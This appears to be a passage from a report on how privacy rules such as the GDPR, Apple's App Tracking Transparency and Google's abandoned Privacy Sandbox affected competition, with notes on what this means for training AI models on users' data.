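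| DMA: combining data across services | Applies if it is a gatekeeper | Applies if it is a gatekeeper | Gatekeepers, whichever method they use |
| Digital Omnibus, if the Council's text becomes law | Would still need consent to send updates | Would have a firmer legal ground for training | Keyboard maker, compared with today |
| US law in general | Can usually train by default | Can usually train by default | Neither, except under special rules such as those on biometric data |

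## What the GDPR did to competition between large and small firms

Small firms probably lost more from the GDPR than large ones. When it took effect in May 2018, websites were far more likely to drop Google's competitors than Google itself, and data became more expensive to keep, especially for smaller firms. But most of the measured rise in market concentration had disappeared by the end of that year, except in advertising. Researchers also struggle to say how much of any change the law caused, because companies worldwide reacted to it, leaving few unaffected firms for comparison.

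### Why asking for consent can favour a large firm

A fixed compliance cost is higher per user for a small company, as in the earlier example of a €20 million rule. Consent requests can disadvantage it further, because people lose patience with them.

*Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011; journal version 2015) models a generalist firm, such as Google News, which covers everything fairly well, and a specialist, such as a celebrity gossip site, which covers one subject better. Both earn more from each user if they can use personal data, because targeted advertisements pay more. In the model, a privacy rule makes each firm ask for consent, and answering takes the user the same small effort whatever the firm offers.

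Suppose the generalist's quality is 10 and the specialist's is 14, but the specialist covers only 20% of what people want to read. Someone who uses only the generalist gains 20% × (14 − 10) = 0.8 by adding the specialist, while someone who uses only the specialist gains 80% × 10 = 8 by adding the generalist. If the nuisance of answering a consent request reduces either gain by 1, people will answer the generalist's request but not the specialist's.

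The specialist therefore has to manage without data. Suppose that with data it earns €2 per user, and without data €1, and that it costs €15 million to launch:

| Possible users | Launch cost per user | Profit per user with data | Profit per user without data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | €3.00 | −€1.00 | −€2.00 |
| 10 million | €1.50 | €0.50 | −€0.50 |
| 20 million | €0.75 | €1.25 | €0.25 |

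The rule makes no difference to the smallest site, which would not have launched anyway, and the largest stays in business with a lower profit. The site with 10 million possible users launches only if there is no rule. If the rule keeps it out, the generalist serves all of its readers' needs instead of 80% of them and earns €10 per user instead of €8, so it gains from the rule even though it also has to obey it.

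Campbell and colleagues find that a specialist that charges for its product can partly make up for the nuisance of giving consent by cutting its price. A free website can't do this, so they expect the most harm in markets funded entirely by advertising. They suggest standard consent forms, which people could answer more quickly. A single consent covering every company would remove the barrier completely, but people could no longer consent to one company and refuse another.

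The model leaves out consumers' dislike of the data use itself. People who don't want one company to know everything about them might prefer the specialist, while people who trust familiar names would favour the generalist even more. The DMA has since weakened the generalist's position, because a gatekeeper needs separate consent to combine data from different services.

### Websites and their suppliers

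Most websites rely on other companies to sell their advertising space, count their visitors or play their videos. A visitor's browser contacts these suppliers directly, so researchers can see which ones a website uses.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, checked more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, connecting as if from France. The average site used 14.5 suppliers just before the GDPR took effect and 12.4 a week later, with most of the cuts made within days of the deadline.

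The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000. The index can rise while a market shrinks if the larger firms lose proportionally less than the smaller ones.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers per site, after one week | Suppliers per site, end of 2018 | Concentration, after one week | Concentration, end of 2018 |
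|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| All suppliers | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |

Google and Facebook account for the initial rise. Without them, concentration among the remaining suppliers would have fallen by 6%. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. The share of sites using Google's platform still fell from 62.8% to 57.2%, but its competitors lost more customers.

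Consent requests don't seem to have caused the rise in concentration. Johnson and colleagues compared websites that used a standard tool for privacy notices and consent with websites that didn't, and found that concentration rose by 25 points on the index in both groups. Few sites showed visitors a list of suppliers, so visitors had little chance to choose Google over a company they had never heard of, and the websites made that choice themselves.

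Websites had a legal reason to choose suppliers carefully, because under the GDPR they can share responsibility for what suppliers do with visitors' data. A publisher that can't check dozens of advertising companies may well keep the one with the largest legal staff. Google may also have had the better product, and the study can't separate the two explanations. But websites with few European visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as those with mostly European visitors. The maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so sites with few European visitors risked as much as the others for much less European business. This suggests that fear of fines played a part.

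Regulators did not fine companies over this kind of tracking until December 2020, when France's authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. In a survey by the EDPB, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the money, staff or equipment to do their work. Weak enforcement is a good explanation for why websites went back to using as many suppliers as before, but it explains Google's initial gain less well, because websites made most of their cuts to suppliers before they could know how regulators would behave.

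The recovery is also hard to interpret. Websites had been adding suppliers at about 6% a year before the GDPR, and without the law they might have had more than 15 each by the end of 2018. Johnson and colleagues had only one observation from before the deadline and no group of unaffected websites, so they trusted their first-week results more.

### A smaller gain in a larger study

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR to six months after. They found that Google's overall market share rose by only 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%. Its share of analytics (tools that study visitors' behaviour) rose by 1.4 points, from 39.4%, while its share of video players fell by 1.1 points. Market concentration rose by 1.7%, a tenth of the increase Johnson and colleagues found in the first week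 after the GDPR took effect.

The difference probably comes partly from where the data were collected. Peukert and colleagues took their main data from computers in California, so they saw what websites showed to American visitors. The GDPR doesn't cover an American who visits an American site. Many of these sites cut back anyway, but the figures may understate what happened to European visitors.

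The larger study has better evidence that the GDPR was responsible. Peukert and colleagues could allow for earlier trends, and they also looked at piracy websites, whose owners are unlikely to worry about privacy law. Those sites didn't significantly change their use of suppliers.

They also found that websites' contacts with outside suppliers fell immediately and then resumed their earlier growth, but the use of cookies from those suppliers stayed lower through November 2018, when the data ended. Miller et al. (2025) and Lefrere et al. (2025) also found that the GDPR reduced the use of tracking tools.

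### The missing apps

The largest reported effects are for phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. In total, about a third of the available apps disappeared. The number of new apps fell by 47% and was still low when the data ended.

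The new apps that were never released matter more than the existing apps that vanished, many of which probably had few users. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so when fewer people try, fewer good apps appear. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, would fall by 32% in the long run.

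It is uncertain how much of this the GDPR caused. Janßen and colleagues compared apps from EU developers with apps from six distant countries, including India, Japan and South Korea. In the year after the GDPR, 42% of the EU apps disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% of apps from the other countries. They take this as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but another worldwide cause would have produced the same pattern.

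Other evidence does point to the GDPR. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to contacts or location, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that didn't (30% against 16%). New apps also became about half as common in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers who were still in business. Even so, it supports the claim that the GDPR removed many apps better than the claim that it removed a third of them.

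Both the law's demands and uncertainty about them seem to have mattered. In the survey, 85% of developers complained of administrative burdens and 36% of not knowing the details of the rules. One developer had removed several small apps "in order to minimize the risk". A large company can ask its lawyers whether a risk is real, but a part-time developer may find it easier to delete the apps.

The study counts apps and doesn't compare large developers with small ones, so it shows a loss of possible competitors but not who gained their users.

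### Costs, profits and investment

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) has the best comparison group. It compares firms that operated only in the EU with firms that operated only in the US, matched by industry and previous cloud use. It uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company, covering about 37,000 firms.

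Demirer and colleagues found that two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms they studied stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than if they had kept pace with American firms. They calculated that the European firms behaved as if the price of data had risen by 22% on average. The rise was 28% for software firms and 15% for manufacturers, and it was smaller for firms with more employees.

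Total production costs rose much less, by about 0.6% for software firms and 0.1% for manufacturers, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. The increase still totals about €18 billion a year across all the EU firms in these industries.

These figures probably understate small firms' disadvantage, because they cover only costs that grow with the amount of data, such as keeping it secure and answering people's requests. They leave out fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer, which take a larger share of a small firm's budget. The study also leaves out firms that operated on both sides of the Atlantic, so it doesn't cover companies like Google and Meta.

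The text of the GDPR seems to be the main cause, since it imposes duties for every record a firm keeps. Enforcement may have added to the effect, because regulators pursued small companies as well as large ones. They fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but a quarter of the published fines in a database that Demirer and colleagues examined were below €2,000, and many small businesses had to pay them.

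Profits show a clearer gap between large and small firms. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) found that small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average company in its sample, while large ones were relatively unaffected. Large companies may have fared better because they had better lawyers and more loyal customers, or because they worried less about being punished, but profit figures can't show which.

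New firms also found it harder to raise money. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology firms fell after the GDPR relative to investment in American ones. Established companies can fund new products from their profits, but start-ups usually need investors. Investors may have reacted to the cost of complying or to uncertainty about the rules. The study covers only the short run, so investment could have recovered once the rules became more familiar.

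### The people who still consent

When some people refuse to share their data, the data a firm still collects can become more valuable, which offsets part of the loss. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied this in online travel. Before the GDPR, some people protected their privacy by deleting cookies, so one person could look like several strangers who had each visited once. When the GDPR let these people refuse tracking altogether, they disappeared from the records. The people who remained had longer and more consistent histories, and advertisers valued their data more on average.

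This reduces the harm to large and small firms alike, but a small firm may still have too few people to learn from, as can happen in federated learning when few users agree.

Refusals also make the economic damage look worse than it is. *Balancing act*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that websites' recorded page views and revenue fell by about 12% after the GDPR. Some of the missing visits and purchases still took place, but the websites' analytics tools no longer recorded them.

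### Whether concentration is the right test

The GDPR is meant to protect people's data and give the EU one set of rules, not to make the advertising industry less concentrated. If it makes personal data harder to trade, it will hurt the companies that trade it, many of which are smaller than Google. AppNexus and LiveRamp, advertising technology companies little known to the people they tracked, were among the suppliers that lost the most market share in Peukert and colleagues' data.

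People did get some of the protection they were promised. Websites used fewer cookies from outside companies, and even Google received data from fewer websites. Suppliers became more likely to disclose what personal data they collected, whether they shared it and how long they kept it. Apps also became less intrusive, although Janßen and colleagues note that this trend had begun before the GDPR. Bamberger and Corren could consider these results a success, because they count it as a gain for privacy when fewer companies collect data.

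But the remaining data was concentrated among fewer companies. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by 19% among suppliers that probably used personal data and by 6% among the others. A week after the deadline, Google's analytics tool was still on 72% of the websites they checked, down from 78%. Visitors to those websites were sending data to fewer companies, but Google could still see visits to most of the sites.

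None of these studies measures the value of the privacy that people gained. The estimated 32% loss to app users counts only the apps they lost, so it doesn't show whether the law did more harm than good.

Defenders of the GDPR can say that competition was never its purpose. That is a good reply to people who want to scrap the law because Google gained market share, but a weaker one to people who want the same protection with less economic harm. A clear official guide for small developers might have saved some useful apps without exposing anybody's data, and earlier action against the largest companies might have made them a less obviously safe choice.

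### How far this carries over to training AI

Cookies mostly let one company collect data about another company's visitors. A chatbot company that trains on its own users' conversations doesn't need an outside supplier, so the main effect that Johnson and colleagues found does not directly apply. It could reappear when a bank or a hospital chooses whose AI to use, because a cautious buyer might prefer a supplier with a large legal department. That supplier could now be OpenAI or Anthropic as easily as Google.

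The theory about consent applies better to training on phones, which generally requires users to opt in, than to training on chats, which often doesn't. Google or Apple can make one request that covers many features. A small keyboard company has to interrupt people just for slightly better word suggestions, so it is in much the same position as the gossip site.

Cost estimates from ordinary firms are a poor guide to the costs of developing AI. Storing text costs little compared with the computing needed to train a large model, so even a 22% rise in the price of data would hardly affect the training budget. The legal right to use the data matters much more, because developers cannot replace it by spending more on storage.

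The results for apps may carry over best to small developers who build products on other companies' models, because they face the same unpredictable demand and similar legal uncertainty. But the GDPR was new in 2018, and developers now have eight years of guidance and court decisions, so a change in the rules might not cause such a sudden retreat.

None of these studies measures whether the GDPR made companies more likely to use federated learning. It can't be inferred from the cloud records, because storage falls whether a firm moves its training onto phones or simply deletes old files. Google's keyboard provides little evidence either, since Google trained its models in a similar way in Europe, India and the United States. A researcher could look for federated learning software in apps from European and American developers and compare how its use changed after May 2018. The GDPR might still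 have had little effect on the smallest developers, who may have had neither the engineers to build such a system nor enough users to make it work.

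## Apple's and Google's own privacy rules for other firms' advertising

Apple and Google have both tried to stop other companies from tracking people between apps and websites for advertising. Apple's rule took effect in 2021 and is still in force, although France and Italy have fined the company over it and Germany has made it agree to change the wording. Google worked on its plan for almost six years and dropped it in October 2025. Apple's rule cost other companies a lot of money, at least for a time, and burdened Apple less than it burdened them. Neither rule was mainly about training models on phones, so they are better evidence of how a platform can limit the data its rivals collect than of the effects of federated learning.

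### The prompt and what Apple's own services were spared

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets advertising companies recognise the same phone in different apps. If someone looks at running shoes in a shopping app, the code helps the shop advertise the same shoes to them in a game. Apps could once read the code unless the phone's owner found and switched on a setting to block this. Trivedi reports in *Anticompetitive Privacy*, a 2024 law review article, that no more than about 30% of users ever did.

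Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) policy has required apps to ask users for permission before tracking their activity across other companies' apps and websites. Users can choose "Allow" or "Ask App Not to Track". Apple's rules also forbid apps from getting round a refusal by other means, such as matching email addresses.

Apple sells advertising too, mainly in its App Store and News apps. It chooses whom to show an advertisement partly by what people have bought, downloaded and read. Apple doesn't count this as tracking, because it defines tracking as combining data from different companies, and all of this data is its own. Its advertising business therefore never has to show the ATT prompt. It shows a different one, which the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), compared with ATT in a preliminary assessment. These were the main differences before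 the recent changes:

| | Other companies' apps | Apple's own advertising |
|---|---|---|
| What the user decides on | Whether the app may "track" them | Whether to have "personalized ads" |
| Explanation of the benefits | One or two sentences | A full paragraph |
| Place of the option to refuse | Top | Bottom |
| Consent requests a user may see | Up to four | At most two |
| When the request began | April 2021 | September 2021 |

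The blogger Nick Heer, quoted in Tsai (2026), *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, found the order of the buttons particularly damning. For the first five months, Apple did not ask its own users at all. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, later fined it €8 million for this under the French version of the rule on reading information from people's devices.

### Who lost and who gained

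Far fewer people could be tracked after ATT. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining App Tracking Transparency*, estimates that the share of American iPhone users who could be tracked fell from 72.6% to 17.9%. Other estimates vary. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) cites consent rates of 11–15% soon after the launch and an industry average of 38% in early 2026. Some of these figures probably cover all users and others only people who saw a prompt.

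The best estimate of what outside data is worth to advertisers comes from an experiment on Facebook and Instagram, reported in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* by Nils Wernerfelt and colleagues, some of them Meta employees. Meta delivered some of the advertisements from more than 70,000 advertisers without using data from outside its own apps. For the median advertiser, the cost of winning one extra customer rose 37%, from $43.88 to $60.19. Small advertisers suffered most. The experiment tested the loss of all this data, whereas ATT removed only part of it.

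Guy Aridor and colleagues studied Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) in *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (2024). They compared Meta campaigns aimed at purchases, which need data from the shop's own website or app, with campaigns aimed at clicks, which Meta can count itself. After ATT, the purchase campaigns became less effective relative to the click campaigns, and online shops that depended heavily on Meta lost revenue.

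Meta estimated in February 2022 that ATT would cost it $10 billion that year, about 8% of its revenue the year before, and its shares lost a quarter of their value. Meta had other troubles at the time, including competition from TikTok, so it had some incentive to blame Apple. Trivedi notes that the company had largely recovered by April 2023. Small app publishers may have had a harder time. The French competition authority found that they depend more on other companies' data, while Meta and Google have a great deal of their own.

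Apple's advertising business grew. According to figures that Trivedi cites, its share of the iPhone downloads that follow a click on an advertisement rose from 17% to 58% in the year to October 2021. These figures probably exaggerate the shift, because ATT made it harder to trace a download to a competitor's advertisement, while Apple could still count its own. Apple's total advertising revenue was about $4 billion a year in 2022, so it can't have gained most of the $10 billion that Meta said it was losing. Kinshuk Jerath, a marketing professor at Columbia whose report Apple sponsored, called the claim that billions had moved from companies like Meta to Apple "speculative". He seems to be right about the billions, but Apple could still have gained a smaller amount unfairly.

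Critics also feared that developers would start charging for free apps. PPC Land reports a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler that compared apps in Apple's store with apps in Google's, where ATT does not apply. The policy raised the chance that an app charged for downloads by 0.071 percentage points, or about 7 apps in every 10,000. Users therefore seem to have paid very little in download charges for the extra privacy, but this result does not show whether developers improved their apps less or made fewer of them.

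### The competition cases

No European authority objected to Apple asking people whether they want to be tracked. They objected to how it asked.

*Targeted advertising*, from France's Autorité de la concurrence, explains that publishers needed two prompts because a user's "Allow" in Apple's box does not count as valid consent under French data protection law. Publishers have to obtain that consent separately with their own form, so a user needs to refuse only once but has to agree twice. If half of users agreed to each request, and decided independently each time, only a quarter would agree to both. Real people are more consistent than that, but publishers will still lose some users who would have accepted a single request.

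Apple asked users for consent only once for its own advertising. The CNIL advised the competition authority that Apple could slightly change its prompt to satisfy French and European law as well, without reducing users' protection. The authority concluded that the double request imposed on other firms was neither necessary nor proportionate, and in March 2025 it fined Apple €150 million, about four hours of Apple's revenue at its 2024 rate.

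The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reached much the same conclusion. It called Apple "super-dominant" in distributing iPhone apps and held that Apple should have let developers obtain consent in a single step. The law firm Portolano Cavallo's *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse* adds that the authority thought the stricter terms favoured Apple's own advertising by letting Apple collect more valuable data than developers could.

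| Country | Outcome | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | Fine of €150 million, March 2025 | Appeal pending |
| Italy | Fine of €98.6 million, December 2025 | Apple said it would appeal |
| Germany | Binding commitments, August 2026, with no fine and no finding that Apple broke the law | New prompt due around the end of the year |
| Poland, Romania | Investigations | No decision reported by August |
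| UK | Claim for £2 billion on behalf of app developers, September 2026 | At an early stage |

In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused Apple's request to exclude from the French appeal the advertising associations that had brought the complaint, according to the tracker entry *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*. The court has yet to rule on the fine. Apple also planned to appeal in Italy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature* (2025). The British claim described in Holt's *Apple has been sued for $2.7 billion over App Tracking Transparency rules* (2026) could cost Apple far more than both fines together. The US government's 2024 antitrust suit against Apple does not mention ATT.

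### Apple's defence and the German settlement

Apple says it is "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*). This is true in the narrow sense that Apple would also have to show the tracking prompt if it bought data about its users from other companies and used it for advertising. But Apple wrote the definition of tracking, which excludes the kind of data that Apple has in abundance.

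When apps share an identifier, dozens of companies that the user has never heard of may end up with a record of the user's activity, whereas when Apple uses App Store purchases, the record stays with one company. Bamberger and Corren, who judge competition cases by how many companies hold people's data, would probably count ATT as a gain. But somebody who has downloaded an app for managing depression might still object to Apple using that fact for advertising, and a definition based only on company boundaries doesn't help them.

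Apple also points to support from the German data protection authorities. They do view ATT favourably, partly because not every app publisher obeys the law, but they don't consider it legally necessary.

Germany has a special law for companies with exceptional power across several markets, and under it Apple may not treat its own services better than its competitors'. Apple rejected the Bundeskartellamt's assessment but offered changes, which will bind it for seven years. An independent trustee will monitor them. PPC Land describes the main ones:

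- The warning symbol of a raised hand and the word "tracking" disappear from the prompt.
- The wording and the order of the options become more similar to those in Apple's own prompt, which also changes.
- Publishers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data.
- Publishers can combine Apple's request with the one that data protection law requires, so that a single answer settles both.

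A publisher can also keep the two requests separate. It may then show Apple's request again after 12 months if the user refused it but agreed to the publisher's own. Apple plans to make the changes in almost all EU countries, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. Rijo (2026) reported in September, in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one*, that iOS 27.2 would replace the old prompt with the new one in five of them.

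Apple still thinks the old prompt was "clear, easy-to-understand and effective", according to Cyprus Mail's *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* (2026). Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, agrees with Apple on this and calls the settlement absurd. He expects that people who don't want to be tracked will again have to work through manipulative text. Andreas Mundt, who heads the Bundeskartellamt, says the agency wants only a free and informed choice and is not trying to raise consent rates.

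Reuter's point about the wording is reasonable. "Tracking" describes what these companies do fairly accurately, and 4,000 characters leaves room for more than a page of persuasion. The regulator could have made the two prompts equally neutral by having Apple describe its own advertising just as bluntly. That would have removed the unequal treatment without making users less likely to refuse. Combining the two requests is much easier to defend, because it saves users time whichever answer they give.

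The German advertising federation ZAW, one of the complainants, believes the outcome provides a substantial basis for damages claims (ZAW, 2026). This looks optimistic, because the case ended without a finding that Apple had broken the law. The French and Italian decisions should be more useful to companies seeking compensation, if they survive the appeals.

### Google's plan to end third-party cookies

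On the web, advertising companies use cookies for much of what they use the advertising identifier for in apps. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in the browser. If a shop's website and a newspaper's website both include code from the same advertising company, that company can place its own cookie when someone visits the shop's site and read it when they visit the newspaper's. This is called a third-party cookie because it belongs to neither site.

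In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome, the most widely used browser, would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox were already blocking many of them. Google also runs the largest online advertising business, and publishers use its software to sell advertising space. It would still have data on what people searched for and what they watched on YouTube. A competitor such as Criteo, a French company that shows people ads for products they have looked at elsewhere, would lose its main source of data.

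Google promised replacements, which it called the Privacy Sandbox. The browser would help choose advertisements and measure their results, and would send advertisers much less information about each person. Google later added similar tools to Android, including On-Device Personalization, a service that would have let outside companies train models on phones.

### Federated Learning of Cohorts

The first replacement that Google tested widely was Federated Learning of Cohorts, or FLoC. It sorted people with similar browsing habits into large groups, called cohorts, and gave websites only the number of the visitor's group. Advertisers could then learn that people in group 12,345, say, often bought hiking boots.

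A simplified example shows how a browser found its group. The browser turns each site's address into a fixed row of numbers, adds up the rows for all the sites visited in the past week, and keeps only the signs of the totals:

| Site visited | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Recipes | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Football | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +1 | −1 | −1 |
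| Code | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Another person who visits the newspaper, the recipe site and a gardening site whose row is +1, −1, −1 has totals of +3, −1 and −1, so they get the same code even though one site differs. Google's version used much longer codes and merged them into groups of at least 2,000 people.

Despite its name, FLoC did not use federated learning in Google's 2021 trial. Each browser applied the same fixed formula to its own history, without training a shared model or sending updates for a server to combine. Google used browsing histories that some Chrome users had synchronised with its servers to form the groups and to check whether any of them revealed something sensitive.

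The groups also protected people less than their size suggests. The trial had about 34,000 groups, and a browser could move to a new one each week, so two weeks allowed more than a billion possible sequences. A company that could recognise a visitor for a few weeks could use the sequence to tell that visitor apart from other people. Alex Berke and Dan Calacci tested this in *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on the Web* (2022) with browsing data from more than 90,000 American devices. They estimated that the sequence would single out more than half of the users after three weeks and more than 95% after four.

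Google ended the trial in July 2021. It replaced FLoC with Topics, which gave advertisers a few broad interests such as "fitness". Murphy and Shrishak call this plan privacy washing.

### The British commitments

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Google in January 2021. It was concerned that Google would restrict tracking by other companies while keeping the ability to track people itself, that Google would favour its own advertising services, and that Chrome users would have too little say in how companies used their data.

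Using data from an experiment that Google had run, the CMA had already estimated that British publishers earned about 70% less from an advertisement when they couldn't personalise it. But those publishers were competing with others who still could, so a ban on personalisation that applied to everyone would probably have cost them less.

Google offered commitments, and the CMA made them legally binding in February 2022. The OECD's *The intersection between competition and data privacy* (2024) summarises them. Google had to involve the CMA and the data protection regulator in testing, limit its own use of personal data, and design the new tools so that they didn't favour its advertising business. It also had to wait at least 60 days before removing cookies, so that the CMA could settle any remaining concerns. The CMA could double this period.

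These terms went much further than a fine. The CMA stepped in before Google had switched off any cookies, whereas Apple's rule had been in force for almost four years when France fined the company over it. Acting early let other companies test Google's replacement while they still had cookies, though ICLE and others who worry about regulators designing products might dislike the precedent.

### What the tests found

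From January 2024 Chrome blocked third-party cookies for 1% of its users. Some of these users had the Privacy Sandbox tools and others did not, and advertising companies could compare both groups with people who still had cookies. Several published the effect on publishers' revenue:

| Who ran or analysed the test | No cookies and no Sandbox tools | No cookies, but with Sandbox tools |
|---|---|---|
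| Google, for larger publishers using Ad Manager | −34% | −20% |
| Google, for publishers using AdSense | −21% | −18% |
| Criteo | Not given | −60% |
| Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi | −29% | −28% |

The last row is the most useful because Google and Criteo both had an interest in the result. In *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (2025), Zhengrong Gu, Garrett Johnson and Shunto Kobayashi found that the tools recovered 4.2% of the revenue that publishers lost without cookies. Google's figures show that the tools recovered about 40% of lost revenue for Ad Manager publishers. Part of the gap may exist because Google's own advertising systems used the new tools, while many other buyers had barely started using them.

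These results have the same problem as the CMA's earlier estimate. An advertiser who could no longer recognise 1% of Chrome users could spend the money on the other 99% instead. If cookies had disappeared for everyone, some of that money would have come back, since companies would still have wanted to advertise. The tests are therefore good evidence that the tools were a poor substitute for cookies in 2024, but weaker evidence of how much publishers would eventually have lost.

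Google postponed the end of cookies three times. In July 2024 it said it would let users choose instead, but in April 2025 it decided not to show them a new prompt for that choice. On 17 October 2025 it retired most of the Privacy Sandbox, including Topics and the tools for choosing and measuring advertisements. It kept some less controversial parts, such as one that helps people sign in to websites. The CMA released Google from its commitments the same day, because Google no longer planned to end cookies, the change that had concerned the CMA.

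So Google's rivals kept their data, and Chrome still allowed tracking by default. The CMA never ordered Google to keep cookies, but its oversight prevented Google from removing them quickly or on terms that favoured itself. It is hard to tell whether Google lost interest because it could no longer gain an advantage or because the replacement didn't work, though the poor test results alone would have been reason enough.

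### Weighing privacy against competition

The OECD uses the term "data privacy defence" for two arguments that a dominant company may make. One is that it should not have to share data that competitors need, because sharing would harm users' privacy. The other is that a restriction on competitors is justified because it gives users more privacy. The second argument applies to Apple's ATT and Google's Privacy Sandbox.

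If the law already requires a privacy protection, the OECD expects data protection authorities to make sure that the company meets the same standard internally, so that it can't use data freely within its own business while imposing strict rules on everybody else. If the company goes beyond the law, as Apple did, an authority has no legal minimum to judge it by. The French authority faced this difficulty with ATT. In 2021 it refused to suspend ATT before the launch and accepted that a company may set its own privacy policy, but four years later it fined Apple for the way the company had carried out that policy.

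Trivedi argues that an American court would probably get stuck in a monopoly case over ATT. The plaintiff would first have to show that Apple has market power and has harmed competition. Trivedi thinks this is possible, because advertisers can't reach iPhone users through Android and because ATT raised costs for Apple's competitors in advertising. Apple would then have to show that the rule benefits consumers. It could argue that privacy helps the iPhone compete with Android phones, or that people had been sharing more data than they would have if they had understood what was happening.

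If the court accepted one of these reasons, the plaintiff could still win in two ways. One is to show that a much less restrictive rule would have protected privacy just as well. For example, Apple's prompt could explain more fully what happens if a user refuses, but judges are reluctant to dictate a prompt's wording and then supervise it. Apple could also show the ATT prompt in its own apps. Compliance would be easy to check, but the change might have little effect if people trust Apple and tap "Allow".

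The other way is to show that the harm outweighs the benefit. Trivedi thinks courts can't do this, because they would have to compare app developers' losses with the value users place on not being tracked, and the two have no common unit. According to Trivedi, no US court had yet tried to weigh harm against benefit when the justification was privacy.

A dollar estimate of the value of privacy would be unreliable, because people seem to value privacy much more when they already have it, as in the gift card experiment. ATT changed this starting point from tracking unless the user objects to no tracking unless the user agrees. A court that measured the value of privacy before the change would get a much lower figure than one that measured it afterwards.

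Trivedi proposes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write general rules, since it enforces both antitrust and privacy law. The FTC would still have to decide how much competition to give up for how much privacy. But it could consult the public and employ specialists, and companies would know the rules in advance.

The European cases suggest that the problem is real but comes up less often than Trivedi fears. France and Italy did not have to decide what privacy is worth, because they found that a single prompt would protect users as well as two. They could rely on data protection authorities to confirm this, which a judge in an American lawsuit can't so easily do. Removing the word "tracking" in Germany was a harder case, because the old wording may have protected some people by discouraging them from agreeing. No small change to the Privacy Sandbox would have preserved both advertisers'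 revenue and users' privacy, but Google gave up before anyone had to decide between them.

### How much this has to do with federated learning

A company can restrict its rivals' access to data without training models on users' phones. Apple did so with App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which needed only a permission prompt and control of the operating system, so even a complete ban on federated learning would not have affected it. Apple can train its own advertising models on App Store data already on its servers.

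ATT gave other companies a reason to look for methods that don't need identifiers, but that doesn't mean they had to turn to federated learning. Meta had a federated learning system, Papaya, by 2022, but it still chooses advertisements using data on its servers. Its business recovered while most iPhone users were still refusing to be tracked. Training on users' phones would not show a small publisher with one app what those users do in other apps, which is the information ATT took away.

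The cases are more relevant to a rule that no platform has yet made, under which Apple or Google could forbid other companies' apps to upload typed text or conversations for training but exempt models trained on the device. Such a rule would sound neutral, as Apple's definition of tracking does, but would favour the company with the most phones. An authority that followed the French and Italian reasoning would accept the rule's aim, then ask whether the platform's own services followed the same rule and whether another method, such as training on sealed servers, would protect users equally well. Google's experience suggests that authorities should ask these questions before the rule takes effect, while rivals still have the data they need to test the alternative.

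## How anonymisation limits the search data that Google's rivals receive

Google's search data helps rivals mainly if it includes rare searches, which depends on what the anonymisation threshold counts. Google used to release a query only if 30 people had typed exactly the same words, which removed nearly every rare query. The European Commission's method, binding since July 2026, requires more than 50 people to have used each word in the query, and removes only 10–20% of distinct queries. Google says this method exposes its users and has asked a court to suspend it. The method does seem to expose users in a small number of searches, but Google's own method discarded far more searches than those.

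### Why rivals want rare searches

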